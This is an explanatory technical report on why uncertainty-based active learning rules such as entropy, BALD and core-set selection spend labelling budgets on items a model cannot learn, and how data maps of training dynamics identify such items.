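# Why uncertainty-based selection spends label budgets on items a model cannot learn

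## Choosing which items to label, and the random baseline

Choosing which items to label by a model's uncertainty can spend much of the labelling budget on items the model never learns to predict. When that happens, the model does no better than one trained on the same number of items drawn at random.

Such rules belong to active learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to train an accurate model from few labels. A label is the answer a person attaches to an item, such as the topic of a document or the reply to a question about a photograph. Raw items often cost almost nothing, while labels are expensive. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites a report that marking the words in recorded speech takes ten times as long as the recording, and marking the individual speech sounds takes up to 400 times as long. Active learning assumes that some items improve a model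 more than others, so choosing well could save much of that work. It has succeeded on several tasks, including topic classification, digit recognition and finding names in text. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) lists these successes before reporting that eight selection methods failed to beat random choice when models were trained to answer questions about images.

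### The labelling loop

Developers start with a large pool of unlabelled items and can afford to label only some of them. Annotators first label a small seed set, normally drawn at random. The developers train a model on the seed set and run it on the whole pool. A selection rule, often called an acquisition function, converts the model's output on each item into a score, and annotators label the highest-scoring items as a batch. These items move from the pool to the training set. The developers then retrain the model, often from scratch, and score the remaining pool again. They repeat this process until the money runs out or the model is accurate enough.

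*On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) follows an earlier survey in sorting selection rules into two families. One scores each item by how informative its label should be, and the other looks for items that together represent the pool. Uncertainty rules belong to the first family. They give an item a high score when the model divides its probability among several answers, on the reasoning that a label the model could already predict adds little.

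Settles illustrates the appeal of uncertainty-based selection with a toy pool of 400 points in two clouds, one per class. A simple classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.7 when trained on 30 random points and 0.9 when trained on 30 points chosen for being close to its current dividing line. The random points are less useful for placing the line because they mostly lie deep inside one cloud or the other. In this example, almost any uncertain point is useful because a straight line separates the clouds well, but this isn't guaranteed in real pools.

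Batch sizes vary a lot between studies. In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They began with 500 labelled items and labelled 500 more in each of seven rounds, ending with 4,000 when the full pool held 60,000. Karamcheti and colleagues began with seed sets of between 5% and 50% of the pool, then labelled a further 10% of the pool at a time. The same model scores every item in a batch, so with batches that large, a blind spot in the model can use up many labels before the next retraining has a chance to correct it.

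### The random baseline and the learning curve

The random baseline uses the same loop and labels the same number of items, but draws them uniformly at random from the pool instead of selecting them by score. For a fair comparison, every selection rule should start from the same seed set and pool. *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) includes this condition in its protocol.

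Random selection is a strong baseline because it takes each kind of item in proportion to its share of the pool. If the test items come from the same source, the training set will resemble the test set. *Baseline Methods for Active Learning*, which describes entries to the Active Learning Challenge competition, found random selection competitive with more complex methods. The gains from active learning may be modest anyway. *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) calls it the least efficient remedy for a shortage of labels, though the paper still found some gain from it after adding strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of labelled items) and semi-supervised learning (training on the unlabelled items too).

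Researchers compare selection rules using learning curves, which plot test accuracy against the number of labels. In Settles's example, a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into baseball and hockey. After 30 labels, its accuracy is 0.810 with uncertainty selection and 0.730 with random selection. Settles counts a rule as superior when its curve lies above the other for most or all of the range. This is sensible because curves can cross, so a comparison at a single point can be misleading. The curves also show how many labels each rule needs to reach the same accuracy. If random selection needs 600 labels to reach an accuracy that a rule reaches with 300, the rule is twice as sample-efficient. The curves must meet once the whole pool is labeled, apart from noise in training, so a selection rule can only change how soon the model reaches that accuracy.

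*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of the method's use in ecology, calls the random baseline the most important reference point and recommends running it repeatedly. According to the review, the reported performance of random sampling differs by as much as 13% between studies that use the same dataset and settings, so a smaller apparent gain over a single random run may be luck. The review also recommends summarizing the whole learning curve, for example by dividing the area under it by the area under the random curve.

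### Simulated annotators

Almost none of this research pays annotators to label items as the rule selects them. Instead, researchers take a labeled dataset, hide the labels, and call the result a pool. When the rule selects an item, they reveal its label. They do this to keep costs down. Margatina and Aletras calculate that a modest study with five rules, ten rounds, five random seeds and five datasets requires training 1,250 models, and real annotators would have to label afresh for each rule.

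In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) name three common assumptions in active learning: each item has one true label, the annotator supplies it without error, and all items cost the same to label. A simulation builds in all three, because it treats the dataset's recorded labels as the truth, mistakes included, and reveals hard labels as quickly as easy ones.

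It is still unclear whether simulation makes active learning look better or worse than it is, and Margatina and Aletras give arguments for both. Simulation could understate active learning because published datasets have often been heavily cleaned, which leaves items so alike that a random subset trains about as good a model as any other. Where the cleaning was poor, bad items stay in the simulated pool and uncertainty-based selection keeps choosing them, while a real project might have a team to remove them. Simulation could also overstate active learning, because researchers often balance the seed set across classes using labels that a real project would not yet have, and their datasets do not drift over time as live data does. Margatina and Aletras lean towards the view that simulation understates active learning, but present this as a hypothesis.

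A team that inspects a batch after buying its labels can keep bad items out of the training set, but the annotators have already spent their time on them. Inspection would also miss any item that looks good to a person. For example, an annotator can easily answer "What is the first word on the black car?", and the team could not tell from the item or its label that the model will get no use from it.

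### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain about a label for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Somebody who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they could not work out how the coin will land from any number of past tosses.

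The coin shows label noise uncertainty (aleatoric uncertainty), which remains however much data anyone collects because the outcome itself varies. The word shows model uncertainty (epistemic uncertainty), which more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" only for doubt about which family of models to use, but this report uses the common, broader sense from here on.

Labels are worth buying to reduce model uncertainty, but they are mostly wasted on label noise. A single set of predicted probabilities does not distinguish the two. Suppose one person knows that a coin is fair and another knows nothing about its bias. Both would assign heads a probability of one half, but the second person would learn a lot about the bias from a hundred tosses, while the first would learn nothing.

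The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the model is given one measurement per item but separate cleanly when it is given two, so the apparent noise was missing information. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) similarly argues that if annotators' instructions affect how much their answers vary, better instructions can reduce variation that people usually consider irreducible.

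Uncertainty that "more data could remove" poses a harder problem, because removing it depends on which data are collected. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example in which a fair coin is tossed once and the result is hidden. Items come from two regions. In region A, every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden toss, and in region B, every label is the result of the hidden toss. If all the training data come from A, a model predicting a label in B is missing exactly one bit of information. None of that is label noise, since anyone who saw the hidden toss would predict perfectly. A single label from B would supply the missing bit, but a million labels from A would not help. Young also considers a version with some noise in region B, where a small share η of the data comes from B, and proves that *n* labels give essentially no benefit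 until *n* is on the order of 1/η.

The construction is artificial, but it matters to anyone who buys labels from a fixed pool. An item can have high model uncertainty, the kind active learning is meant to target, even when no labels from the pool would remove it.

### Why a model may fail to learn an item

An item is unlearnable for a given model if the model does not predict the item's label even after training on that item. Items can be unlearnable for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

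- The recorded label is wrong. One item in the data of Snijders and colleagues describes a man sitting in a beached canoe by a lake, and asks whether it follows that a man is sitting outside. The dataset records "neutral". The model predicted that it does follow, with a confidence of 0.98, and most readers would side with the model.
- The question has several right answers and the dataset records one. Karamcheti and colleagues give the example "What is on the shelf?", about a shelf with more than one object on it.
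- The item calls for a skill the model lacks. Reading the word on a car is one such skill. Arithmetic with dates is another: a passage gives a baseball player's year of birth as 1989, and the model has to judge the claim that he is in his forties.
- The answer depends on knowledge that is absent from the input. Nothing in a photograph of a blanket tells a model what the symbol on the blanket means.
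- The input is foreign to the task. Settles recounts a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learning program composed its own images of handwritten characters for people to label. Many of the images contained no recognisable symbol at all, only hybrids of several. Drawing items from a pool of real data was partly a response to this, though a pool scraped from the web can still hold plenty of junk.

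Wrong labels and questions with several right answers are both properties of the dataset, so they remain when developers change the model. The two are easy to confuse. Gruber and colleagues insist on separating annotation error from legitimate differences between annotators, but a dataset with one label per item offers no direct way to do so. An error needs correcting, whereas the shelf question needs either clearer wording or a label that records the spread of answers.

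Which skills and knowledge are missing depends on the model. A model with a built-in text reader, or one trained on far more images and text, may label the car and the blanket easily. For a model without the skill, more labels of similar items probably help very little, because it can learn almost nothing about the word on one car from the word on another. Foreign inputs depend on the model only in some cases. No model can name the symbol in an image that contains none, but an input may also be strange only relative to what a particular model has seen.

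Whether a model can learn a wrong label depends on the model and its training. A large enough network, trained for long enough, may memorise the wrong answer. The label then counts as learned, but it doesn't help the model with new items.

Whether unlearnable items occur singly or in groups matters as much as why they are unlearnable. A single outlier, which Karamcheti and colleagues call a global outlier, differs from everything else in the dataset and often results from a labelling mistake. Collective outliers, such as questions about text in images, resemble each other but differ as a group from the rest of the dataset, though each may look normal by itself. A group is much worse for a label budget. A single outlier uses one label and then leaves the pool. With a group, the model fails to learn from the first item labelled, so the remaining members keep their high scores and the rule selects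 them too. Snijders and colleagues use "collective outliers" more loosely, for hard-to-learn items in general, including label errors.

### Reward models and preference pairs

Much of the human labelling behind today's chatbots goes into reward models, which developers train on human judgements to score another model's outputs. Each judgement is usually a preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same prompt and a label for the one an annotator prefers. The reward model learns to give the preferred output the higher score, and developers then use the scores to train the other model to produce outputs that people like. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Margatina and Aletras treat it and active learning as separate approaches, and suggest that active learning could make better use of the human feedback. The active learning loop needs little change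 to work with preference pairs. The pool becomes a stock of unlabelled pairs, and the selection rule decides which pairs an annotator compares. As with the question about the shelf, two careful annotators may disagree about a pair of almost equally good answers and both be right.

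## Why uncertainty and disagreement scores rank unlearnable items high

A selection rule must score an item before it is labelled. The score can depend on the model's current predictions, or on how close the item is to items that already have labels, but not on what happens once the model trains on the new label. An item that the model would learn at once can therefore get the same score as one it will never learn.

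Roy and McCallum warned in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction* (2001) that uncertainty-based selection "often fails" because it picks outliers, whose labels do little to improve predictions on most test items. They similarly criticized committee methods, which train several models on the same labels and select the items on which the models disagree. These methods can use labels to rule out models without changing the error rate.

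Settles illustrates the problem with an example in which a line separates two classes. One unlabelled item lies exactly on the line but resembles nothing else in the pool. An uncertainty rule selects it, although the label of a more typical item would probably teach the model more about the data as a whole. A developer could lower the outlier's rank by multiplying each item's score by its average similarity to the rest of the pool. This would be much less effective against a large group of unlearnable items, because they resemble one another.

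### Scores from a single prediction

The simplest score is least confidence, which is one minus the probability of the model's top answer. If p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for item x, the score is

1 − max p(y | x)

with the maximum taken over all labels. Entropy uses the whole distribution:

H(p) = −Σ p(y | x) log₂ p(y | x)

with the sum taken over all labels. It comes out in bits. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one label, 1 bit when it splits evenly between two, and log₂ n when it splits evenly among n.

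With two labels, least confidence and entropy rank the pool in the same order, but with three or more their rankings can differ. A model that gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a least confidence score of 0.5 and an entropy of 1 bit. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, least confidence falls to 0.4 but entropy rises to 1.37 bits.

Least confidence and entropy both rise when a model spreads its probability evenly over more answers, which matters for tasks with many possible answers. The largest set of human-written image questions that Karamcheti and colleagues used has 3,130 possible answers. Suppose a model has learned that the question about the first word on the black car calls for a word, but it cannot read, so it spreads its probability evenly over 100 words. Least confidence is then 0.99 and entropy is 6.6 bits. If the model splits its probability evenly among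 four objects on a shelf, the scores are 0.75 and 2 bits. For a question about the colour of a bus, where the model splits its probability evenly between two colours but could soon learn the difference, the scores are 0.5 and 1 bit. Both rules would select the reading question for labelling first and the bus question last.

The model in this example cannot read the word on the car, and its probabilities correctly reflect that. Better calibration, meaning a closer match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, would not lower the score, because a perfectly calibrated model that cannot read should still be very unsure about the word. Poor calibration causes a separate problem, which Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025) show with a digit classifier in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*. They corrupted the classifier's confidence by scaling its raw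 outputs by a random factor for each image. Over 50 rounds of 10 labels, least confidence then selected uninformative images and ended with lower accuracy than a rule that corrects for calibration error.

Not every unlearnable item scores high. The selection rule has no access to the recorded label, so a wrong label cannot raise the score by itself. For example, the model was 0.98 confident about the man in the beached canoe, whose recorded label was probably a mistake. That item's least-confidence score is therefore 0.02, near the bottom of any ranking. Mislabelled items get high uncertainty scores mainly when the input confuses both the model and the annotator.

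### Scores from several predictions

A second group of scores compares several versions of a model. These can be separately trained networks (an ensemble) or one network run several times with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network, normally only during training. If developers leave dropout on at prediction time, each pass switches off a different part and gives a slightly different answer. They can then treat the passes as a rough sample of the models that fit the data. Karamcheti and colleagues used ten passes per item. Each pass or network is a "member" below, and p₁ to p_K are the predictions of K members.

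Dropout entropy averages the predictions from several dropout passes into one distribution, p̄, and takes its entropy, H(p̄). Averaging reduces the effect of any single pass, but an item still scores high if every pass gives an uncertain prediction. If each pass spread its probability evenly over the same 100 words, the reading question would again score about 6.6 bits.

BALD, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, subtracts something from this. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, began from the quantity they wanted, which is how much a label should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters:

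H(parameters | data) − expected H(parameters | data, new label)

The expectation runs over the labels that the model itself considers possible. Computing this directly is very hard. A network has too many parameters, and the developers would have to update the model for every possible label of every item. But the quantity is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric. What the label would reveal about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the label. Houlsby and colleagues could therefore compute it from predictions alone:

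BALD(x) = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The BALD score is the entropy of the mean prediction minus the mean entropy of the members' predictions. *BatchBALD* (2019), which extends the method to batches, explains that the score is high when each member is confident but the members disagree, making their average prediction uncertain.

Two members and a yes/no question are enough to show the difference.

| Members' probabilities of "yes" | Mean | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy of the members | BALD |
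|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1.00 | 0 |

Dropout entropy gives all three items the maximum of 1 bit, so it cannot rank them. BALD ranks the item with confident disagreement first and gives a score of zero to the item for which both members predict even odds. Every member should predict even odds for a fair coin, so BALD, computed exactly, also gives pure label noise a score of zero.

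The table also shows a weakness of scores from a single network. Each network in the first pair has an entropy of 0.29 bits and each in the last pair has 1 bit, so a rule that used only one network would rank the coin flip above the item whose label could settle a real disagreement. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. If two items have about the same ensemble entropy but the members disagree clearly more about one of them, at least one member must give that item lower entropy than the other item.

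Vote entropy, another disagreement score that Settles describes, offers less protection than BALD. Each member votes for its top label, and the score is the entropy of the votes. If two members give a label probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they vote for different labels and the item gets the highest possible score, although its BALD score is about 0.0003. Settles also describes a score based on the members' average divergence from their mean prediction, which is algebraically the same as BALD.

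Houlsby and colleagues explain why an earlier method, maximum entropy sampling, leaves out the subtracted term. It was designed for predicting quantities whose noise is the same for every input, so the term is constant and doesn't affect the ranking. In classification, the noise varies from item to item, and a rule without the term keeps selecting items from the noisiest region of the data. Houlsby and colleagues expected BALD to remove this problem.

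### A pool full of ambiguous digits

Mukhoti and colleagues tested this with deliberately ambiguous images. They used a generative network to blend the internal codes of two digits from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into one image. They drew each blend's labels at random from the probabilities that an ensemble of digit classifiers gave it, so a blend halfway between a 4 and a 9 could carry either label.

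The pool held 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Training began with 20 ordinary digits, and each round added the five highest-scoring images until the training set reached 300. A single network with an entropy score never exceeded 50% accuracy. The paper's own method fits a density to the network's internal features and selects images unlike those already labelled. It reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels. BALD's score, computed on an ensemble of three networks, also did much better than single-network entropy. The density method also beat entropy computed on the same ensemble, by a margin that grew as labels were added.

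On a pool of ordinary digits only, the scores' results were much closer. Single-network entropy needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy, ensemble entropy 185 and BALD 155. Much of the damage therefore comes from ambiguity in the pool, as the formulas predict. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) repeated the test with the same mix of images and the same seed and batch sizes. Two ensembles that need less compute because they duplicate only a network's last layer finished with about the same accuracy as a full ensemble, so the result doesn't depend on one way of measuring disagreement.

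The test is easier for BALD than a real pool would be. Mukhoti and colleagues wanted blends that looked like digits, so they used an ensemble's disagreement to filter out junk images. BALD also measures disagreement, so the pool kept only images on which similar networks had already disagreed little. The remaining difficulty was almost all label noise, which BALD's formula subtracts. The pool had no images that required a skill the model lacked.

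Mukhoti and colleagues also report no random baseline, and in this pool it would have been weak. Only one image in 61 is an ordinary digit, so 280 random draws would contain about five. The experiment shows that disagreement beats entropy when label noise dominates the pool, but not that entropy does worse than random choice there.

### Why BALD can still favour unlearnable items

BALD was among the eight methods that failed to beat random choice in the tests by Karamcheti and colleagues. If the exact BALD score ignores label noise, the failure must have another cause, possibly that the tests used an approximate score.

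The small number of dropout passes, ten, is a poor explanation on its own for why unlearnable items rank high. With so few passes, the BALD estimate tends to be slightly low, by about 10% when the passes differ only a little, and its error varies from item to item. In a pool of 400,000, the top of the ranking will include many items whose estimates were high by luck. This makes the rule behave more like random selection, but gives no obvious reason for it to prefer unlearnable items.

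A bigger problem may lie in the dropout masks themselves. Suppose dropout shifts the log-odds of "yes" up or down by 1 on every item, whether or not the model lacks data there. An item at even odds then gets predictions of 0.73 and 0.27, for a BALD score of 0.16. For an item with log-odds of 4, about a 98% chance of "yes", the same shift gives predictions of 0.993 and 0.953, for a score of 0.013. BALD is about twelve times higher for the item at even odds. If that item is a coin flip, BALD counts label noise as model uncertainty, and averaging over more passes wouldn't correct the error.

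*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) also points out that BALD simulates future labels using the model's own predictions and assumes the model will update on them by Bayes' rule. A network retrained by gradient descent may change quite differently. Even so, selecting items by this kind of score is often better than choosing them at random, according to the paper.

A missing skill can produce a high BALD score without any estimation error. Suppose neither of two members can read. For the word on the car, one gives "taxi" a probability of 0.95 and "police" 0.05, and the other gives the reverse. BALD is 0.71, as in the first row of the table. The item isn't noisy, since anyone who looks at the car can give the answer. If the label turns out to be "taxi", that strongly favours the first member, but that member was right by luck and will do no better on the next car.

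BALD assumes that when members disagree, one of them is right, but none is right when the whole model family lacks the needed skill. Settles describes a standard way to split the error of a model that predicts quantities into noise from the labels, bias from the limits of the model family, and variance from the particular training set. Choosing better items can reduce only the variance. A missing skill is a form of bias, but it can make members disagree, and BALD scores that disagreement as if more labels would resolve it.

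This kind of disagreement may fade with training on more reading questions, because every member might learn to spread its probability over the same common words. BALD would then drop towards zero while entropy stayed high, so a BALD rule could select from a group of reading questions for fewer rounds than an entropy rule would. The timing would depend on the network and on how many such questions were already in the training set.

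Even a correct BALD score can rank unlearnable items high, because information about parameters isn't always useful for prediction. For example, a pool might contain 1,000 yes/no items, 900 of which have answers unrelated to any other item, so a model can only memorise them. If half the members of a large ensemble confidently say "yes" to each of these and half say "no", each scores 1 bit. The other 100 items share a pattern, and on each of them half the members give "yes" a probability of 0.75 and half give it 0.25, for a score of 0.19 bits. BALD therefore selects all 900 isolated items before any of the 100 that share a pattern. Each of those 900 labels provides one bit of information about the parameters, but that information doesn't help the model predict any other item.

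Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that BALD is prone to favour data of limited relevance because it ignores which inputs the model will have to handle. Across a range of datasets and models, they got better predictions from a score that measures information about predictions rather than parameters. Roy and McCallum made much the same complaint about committees. Houlsby and colleagues (2011) had partly addressed the problem with a version of BALD that averages over "nuisance" parameters and counts only information about the rest. To use it, developers need to know which parameters are a nuisance, and they usually don't in a neural network, where one weight affects many predictions.

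These explanations fit different items. A shelf question with several right answers is mostly label noise, so an accurate BALD score should be low once the members agree on the spread of answers. If a BALD rule keeps selecting such questions, the cause is probably a poor estimate. A missing skill or missing knowledge better explains why questions about text in an image or the meaning of a symbol rank high, and a more accurate posterior might not help with them.

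Karamcheti and colleagues attribute BALD's choices to the model's low confidence but high variance on these items. They measure variance by how much the probability of the recorded answer changes during training. This is related to disagreement between dropout masks but isn't the same quantity, so it cannot settle which explanation is right. Comparing BALD scores from dropout with scores from separately trained networks on the same items would help separate estimation error from other causes.

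### Core-set selection

Core-set selection makes no use of the predicted probabilities. It tries to choose a labelled set that covers the pool, so that no unlabelled item lies far from a labelled one. Finding the best such set is expensive, and the usual shortcut picks items one at a time. If z(x) is the network's internal representation of an item, the score is

min ‖z(x) − z(l)‖

with the minimum taken over all labelled items l. The rule selects the item with the largest value, counts it as labelled, and recalculates the distances before choosing the next.

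Core-set selection gives an unlearnable item a high score if its representation is unusual. That might be true of a photograph crowded with shop signs or an image with no recognisable content. Uncertainty about the answer doesn't itself raise the score, as it does with entropy, so an ambiguous question about an ordinary picture could easily get a low score. Selecting one item from a tight cluster also immediately lowers its neighbours' scores. In theory, this makes core-set selection the rule least likely to keep selecting one kind of item.

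The protection depends on how the items are represented. Karamcheti and colleagues tried measuring distance between questions, between images, and between combined representations of both. A question about the word on a car and one about the word on a wall are close together as text, but their photographs may have nothing in common. A rule that compares images could therefore treat each question that requires reading text as different from those already labelled. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that the network never learns a meaningful representation of such items, so they continue to look different from the labelled set.

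Shortcuts to save computing time weakened the protection further. On the full set of image questions, one round of core-set selection would have taken about 20 hours on a graphics processor, so Karamcheti and colleagues compressed the representations and recalculated distances only after every 2,000 selections. Between recalculations, a cluster far from the labelled set keeps its high scores no matter how many of its members have already been selected. Results from this version may not hold for full core-set selection, though they ran the exact method on their two small datasets.

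### How the same kind of item comes up again

Retraining should keep uncertainty-based selection from repeatedly choosing the same kind of item. Suppose a model confuses buses with lorries. An entropy rule selects a batch of both, annotators label it, and after retraining the model can tell them apart. Entropy then falls on the buses and lorries still in the pool, so the rule selects other items. This works because the labels change the model's predictions for similar items.

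Labelling some items in an unlearnable group does not lower the scores of the rest, so they stay at the top of the ranking. Karamcheti and colleagues describe a "vicious cycle" of this kind for core-set selection, and the same reasoning applies to any score that stays high after labelling.

Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 items ask about text in images, that all of them score above everything else, and that annotators label 500 items per round. The first four rounds then go entirely to reading questions and add almost nothing useful to the seed set. Random selection would spend about 400 of those 2,000 labels on reading questions and 1,600 on items the model can learn. Real rankings are more mixed, but even a partial preference for reading questions shifts labels in the same direction.

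Large batches waste more labels, even on item types the model can learn. According to *BatchBALD*, BALD was meant for choosing one item at a time and retraining immediately. Because retraining a deep network is slow, developers usually select the top-scoring items together, which amounts to adding up their separate scores. Suppose a batch contains ten near-copies of an item to which two equally plausible members assign probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The ten scores add up to 7.1 bits, but learning which member is right yields at most 1 bit. The first few labels provide nearly all of that information, so the rest add little.

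The cycle can also end before the group runs out, even if the model hasn't improved. A network that memorises the words on a few hundred cars may start giving confident wrong answers for the others. Their entropy then drops, and the rule selects items outside the group even though the model still can't read the words.

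## Data maps: finding items a model does not learn

A record of a model's training can show whether the model learns an item, which a score computed before labelling cannot do. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) use such a record in *Dataset Cartography*. After every epoch (one full pass through the training data), they log the probability that the model gives to each item's recorded label. They then plot each item's mean probability across epochs against its standard deviation to make a data map.

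### Two numbers for each item

Suppose training lasts E epochs, and p_e(y* | x) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label y* after epoch e. The item's gold-label confidence is

μ = (1/E) Σ p_e(y* | x)

and its variability is

σ = √[(1/E) Σ (p_e(y* | x) − μ)²]

with both sums taken over the epochs. "Gold label" is the field's usual term for the label in the dataset, whether or not it is right. Swayamdipta and colleagues also use a coarser measure, correctness, which is the share of epochs in which the recorded label is the model's top answer.

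Here are three invented items from a task with two possible answers.

| Item | Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1 to 5 | Gold-label confidence | Variability | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 5 of 5 |
| Ambiguous | 0.30, 0.80, 0.20, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 2 of 5 |
| Hard-to-learn | 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 of 5 |

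By the last epoch, the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to the hard-to-learn item's recorded label and 0.98 to the other answer, so its uncertainty about the item is low. Least confidence depends only on the probability of the top answer, so the easy item and the hard-to-learn item both score 0.02. An uncertainty rule would skip both and select the ambiguous item, which scores 0.40. The map can separate the easy item from the hard-to-learn one because it uses the recorded label.

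Swayamdipta and colleagues mention this difference from active learning only in a footnote, and it is easy to miss. *SOI Matters* (2025), which applies data maps to pretrained language models, describes confidence as the average of the model's highest predicted probabilities. Taken literally, this definition would give the hard-to-learn item a confidence of 0.95 and the easy item 0.90, so the map would show both as easy.

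Some hard-to-learn items are also uncertain. For example, the model that cannot read spreads its probability evenly over 100 words for the first word on the black car. It gives the recorded word a probability of 0.01 after every epoch, so gold-label confidence is 0.01 and variability is zero, while the least-confidence score is 0.99. The hard-to-learn region can therefore contain both items that an uncertainty rule ranks first and items that it ranks last.

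### What the regions contain

Swayamdipta and colleagues drew maps for four text datasets using RoBERTa-large, a language model released in 2019. One dataset was WinoGrande, which tests common sense with about 40,000 sentences, each with a blank that the model fills with one of two names or nouns. Another was SNLI, which has about 550,000 sentence pairs. The model judges whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, which is the task Snijders and colleagues studied.

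All the maps look broadly alike. Most items fall in the easy-to-learn region, with high gold-label confidence and low variability. A smaller group falls in the hard-to-learn region, where confidence and variability are both low. A third group, the ambiguous items, has high variability.

Some labels in the hard-to-learn region are plainly wrong. One SNLI item pairs a description of pedestrians walking down a street with the statement that they are outside, and the pair is labeled a contradiction. Other labels are defensible but arbitrary. In one WinoGrande item, Aaron can hit the snooze button a lot in the mornings and Samuel can't, and the task is to choose which of them has to be at work at 10 am. The label is Aaron, but Swayamdipta and colleagues judged Samuel equally plausible. WinoGrande's hard-to-learn region is much sparser than SNLI's, perhaps because WinoGrande's creators checked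 the labels more rigorously.

In the part of SNLI where five people labeled each item, annotators also disagree more about items with low gold-label confidence. Variability adds little information about agreement once confidence is known. This suggests that low confidence partly reflects uncertainty from label noise.

Swayamdipta and colleagues argue that variability captures model uncertainty, but on WinoGrande, variability across epochs had a correlation of only about 0.39 with variability across dropout passes, so one accounts for roughly 15% of the variance in the other. The dropout figures came from a model that had not trained on those items, which may have lowered the correlation. Still, Karamcheti and colleagues used variability during training to explain which items BALD selects, and a correlation this low gives that explanation limited support.

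### The label-flip test

Swayamdipta and colleagues tested whether low confidence identifies wrong labels by flipping the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's training items, about 400. They chose these items from the easy-to-learn region to avoid flipping labels that were already wrong. After retraining, the flipped items had lower confidence than before, and some had also become more variable.

A linear classifier trained on gold-label confidence alone separated flipped items from clean ones with an F1 score of 100% on a balanced test set, meaning it caught every flipped item and flagged no clean ones. A similar classifier that used only variability reached 70%.

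This was an easy test. The model had learned these items well with their original labels, so each planted error contradicted a pattern that many other items supported. Real annotators probably make more of their mistakes on confusing items, where the model has less evidence about the correct label.

The classifier flagged far fewer items in the original data: 31 of about 40,000 in WinoGrande and 15,000 of about 500,000 in SNLI. Two members of the team then relabelled a sample of flagged and unflagged items without seeing the existing labels or which items had been flagged.

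| Dataset | Flagged items found mislabelled or ambiguous | Unflagged items found mislabelled or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 67% | 13% |
| SNLI | 76% | 4% |

The paper describes samples of 50 items from each group, which cannot be right for WinoGrande's flagged items, since there were only 31.

Most flagged items did have a problem, but the classifier probably missed most of the problem items. In SNLI, 76% of the 15,000 flagged items is about 11,400, while 4% of the other 485,000 is about 19,400. The same calculation for WinoGrande gives about 21 flagged problem items and 5,200 unflagged ones. These estimates are rough because 4% of a sample of 50 is only two items, but the WinoGrande gap is too large to be explained by sampling error. Low gold-label confidence is therefore good evidence that an item is faulty or ambiguous, at least in the extreme corner of the map, but high confidence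 is much weaker evidence that an item is sound.

*Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) compares data maps with Confident Learning, which looks for label errors using predictions from models that did not train on the item. The paper evaluates both methods by the accuracy of models trained on the filtered Russian-language data. It leaves expert checks of the flagged items to future work, so it has no figure comparable to the 67% and 76%. It also proposes combining the methods, on the grounds that an item flagged by both is very likely to be a genuine error.

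### Training on the hardest third

A model trained only on items with low gold-label confidence should do badly if those items were useless. Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the items in each dataset by their map measures, kept a third of them and trained RoBERTa-large from scratch on that third. *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps* (Bishnu and Gondoputro, 2022), a small student project, repeated the experiment on SNLI with the smaller DistilRoBERTa. The table gives accuracy in percent on held-out items from the same dataset.

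| Training items | WinoGrande, RoBERTa-large | SNLI, RoBERTa-large | SNLI, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 79.7 | 92.0 | 89.8 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 91.3 | 87.9 |
| Hardest third | 77.9 | 91.8 | 58.6 |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7 | 92.2 | 88.9 |

Training on the hardest third of WinoGrande beat training on a random third by 4.6 points, so low confidence alone does not prove that an item is useless. But that third contains about 13,000 items, and the classifier flagged only 31 items as probable errors. Nearly all of the hardest third must therefore lie outside the extreme corner of the map, and many of its items are probably also ambiguous. The result doesn't show that a model gains anything from the items it never learns.

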